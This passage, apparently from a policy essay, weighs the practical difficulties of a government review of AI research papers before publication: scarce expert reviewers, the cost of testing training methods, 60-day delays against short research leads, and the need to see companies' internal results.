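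A cryptologist can often judge an attack on a cipher from the paper alone. A reviewer of a new training method may have to train a model to find out whether the method works at scale, which would take far more than four hours and could cost a great deal. Few people can do this work well, and the government would compete for them with the companies whose papers they reviewed. The June executive order asked Kupor's office to expand hiring of cybersecurity specialists, but not everyone who can find software flaws can assess a training method.

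Delays would be a problem even with enough staff. Machine-learning researchers usually post papers without waiting for a journal, and a 60-day review could take up most of a three-month lead. Authors abroad could post the same idea while an American paper was under review.

If the review covered only a few companies, the number of papers would be manageable, and the NSA could probably spare nine reviewers. But those companies already keep most of their important methods secret, so reviewers who saw only the papers meant for publication would learn little. They would also need to see internal results. AI models can produce those much faster than people can read them, so the workload would depend mainly on which results the companies had to report.
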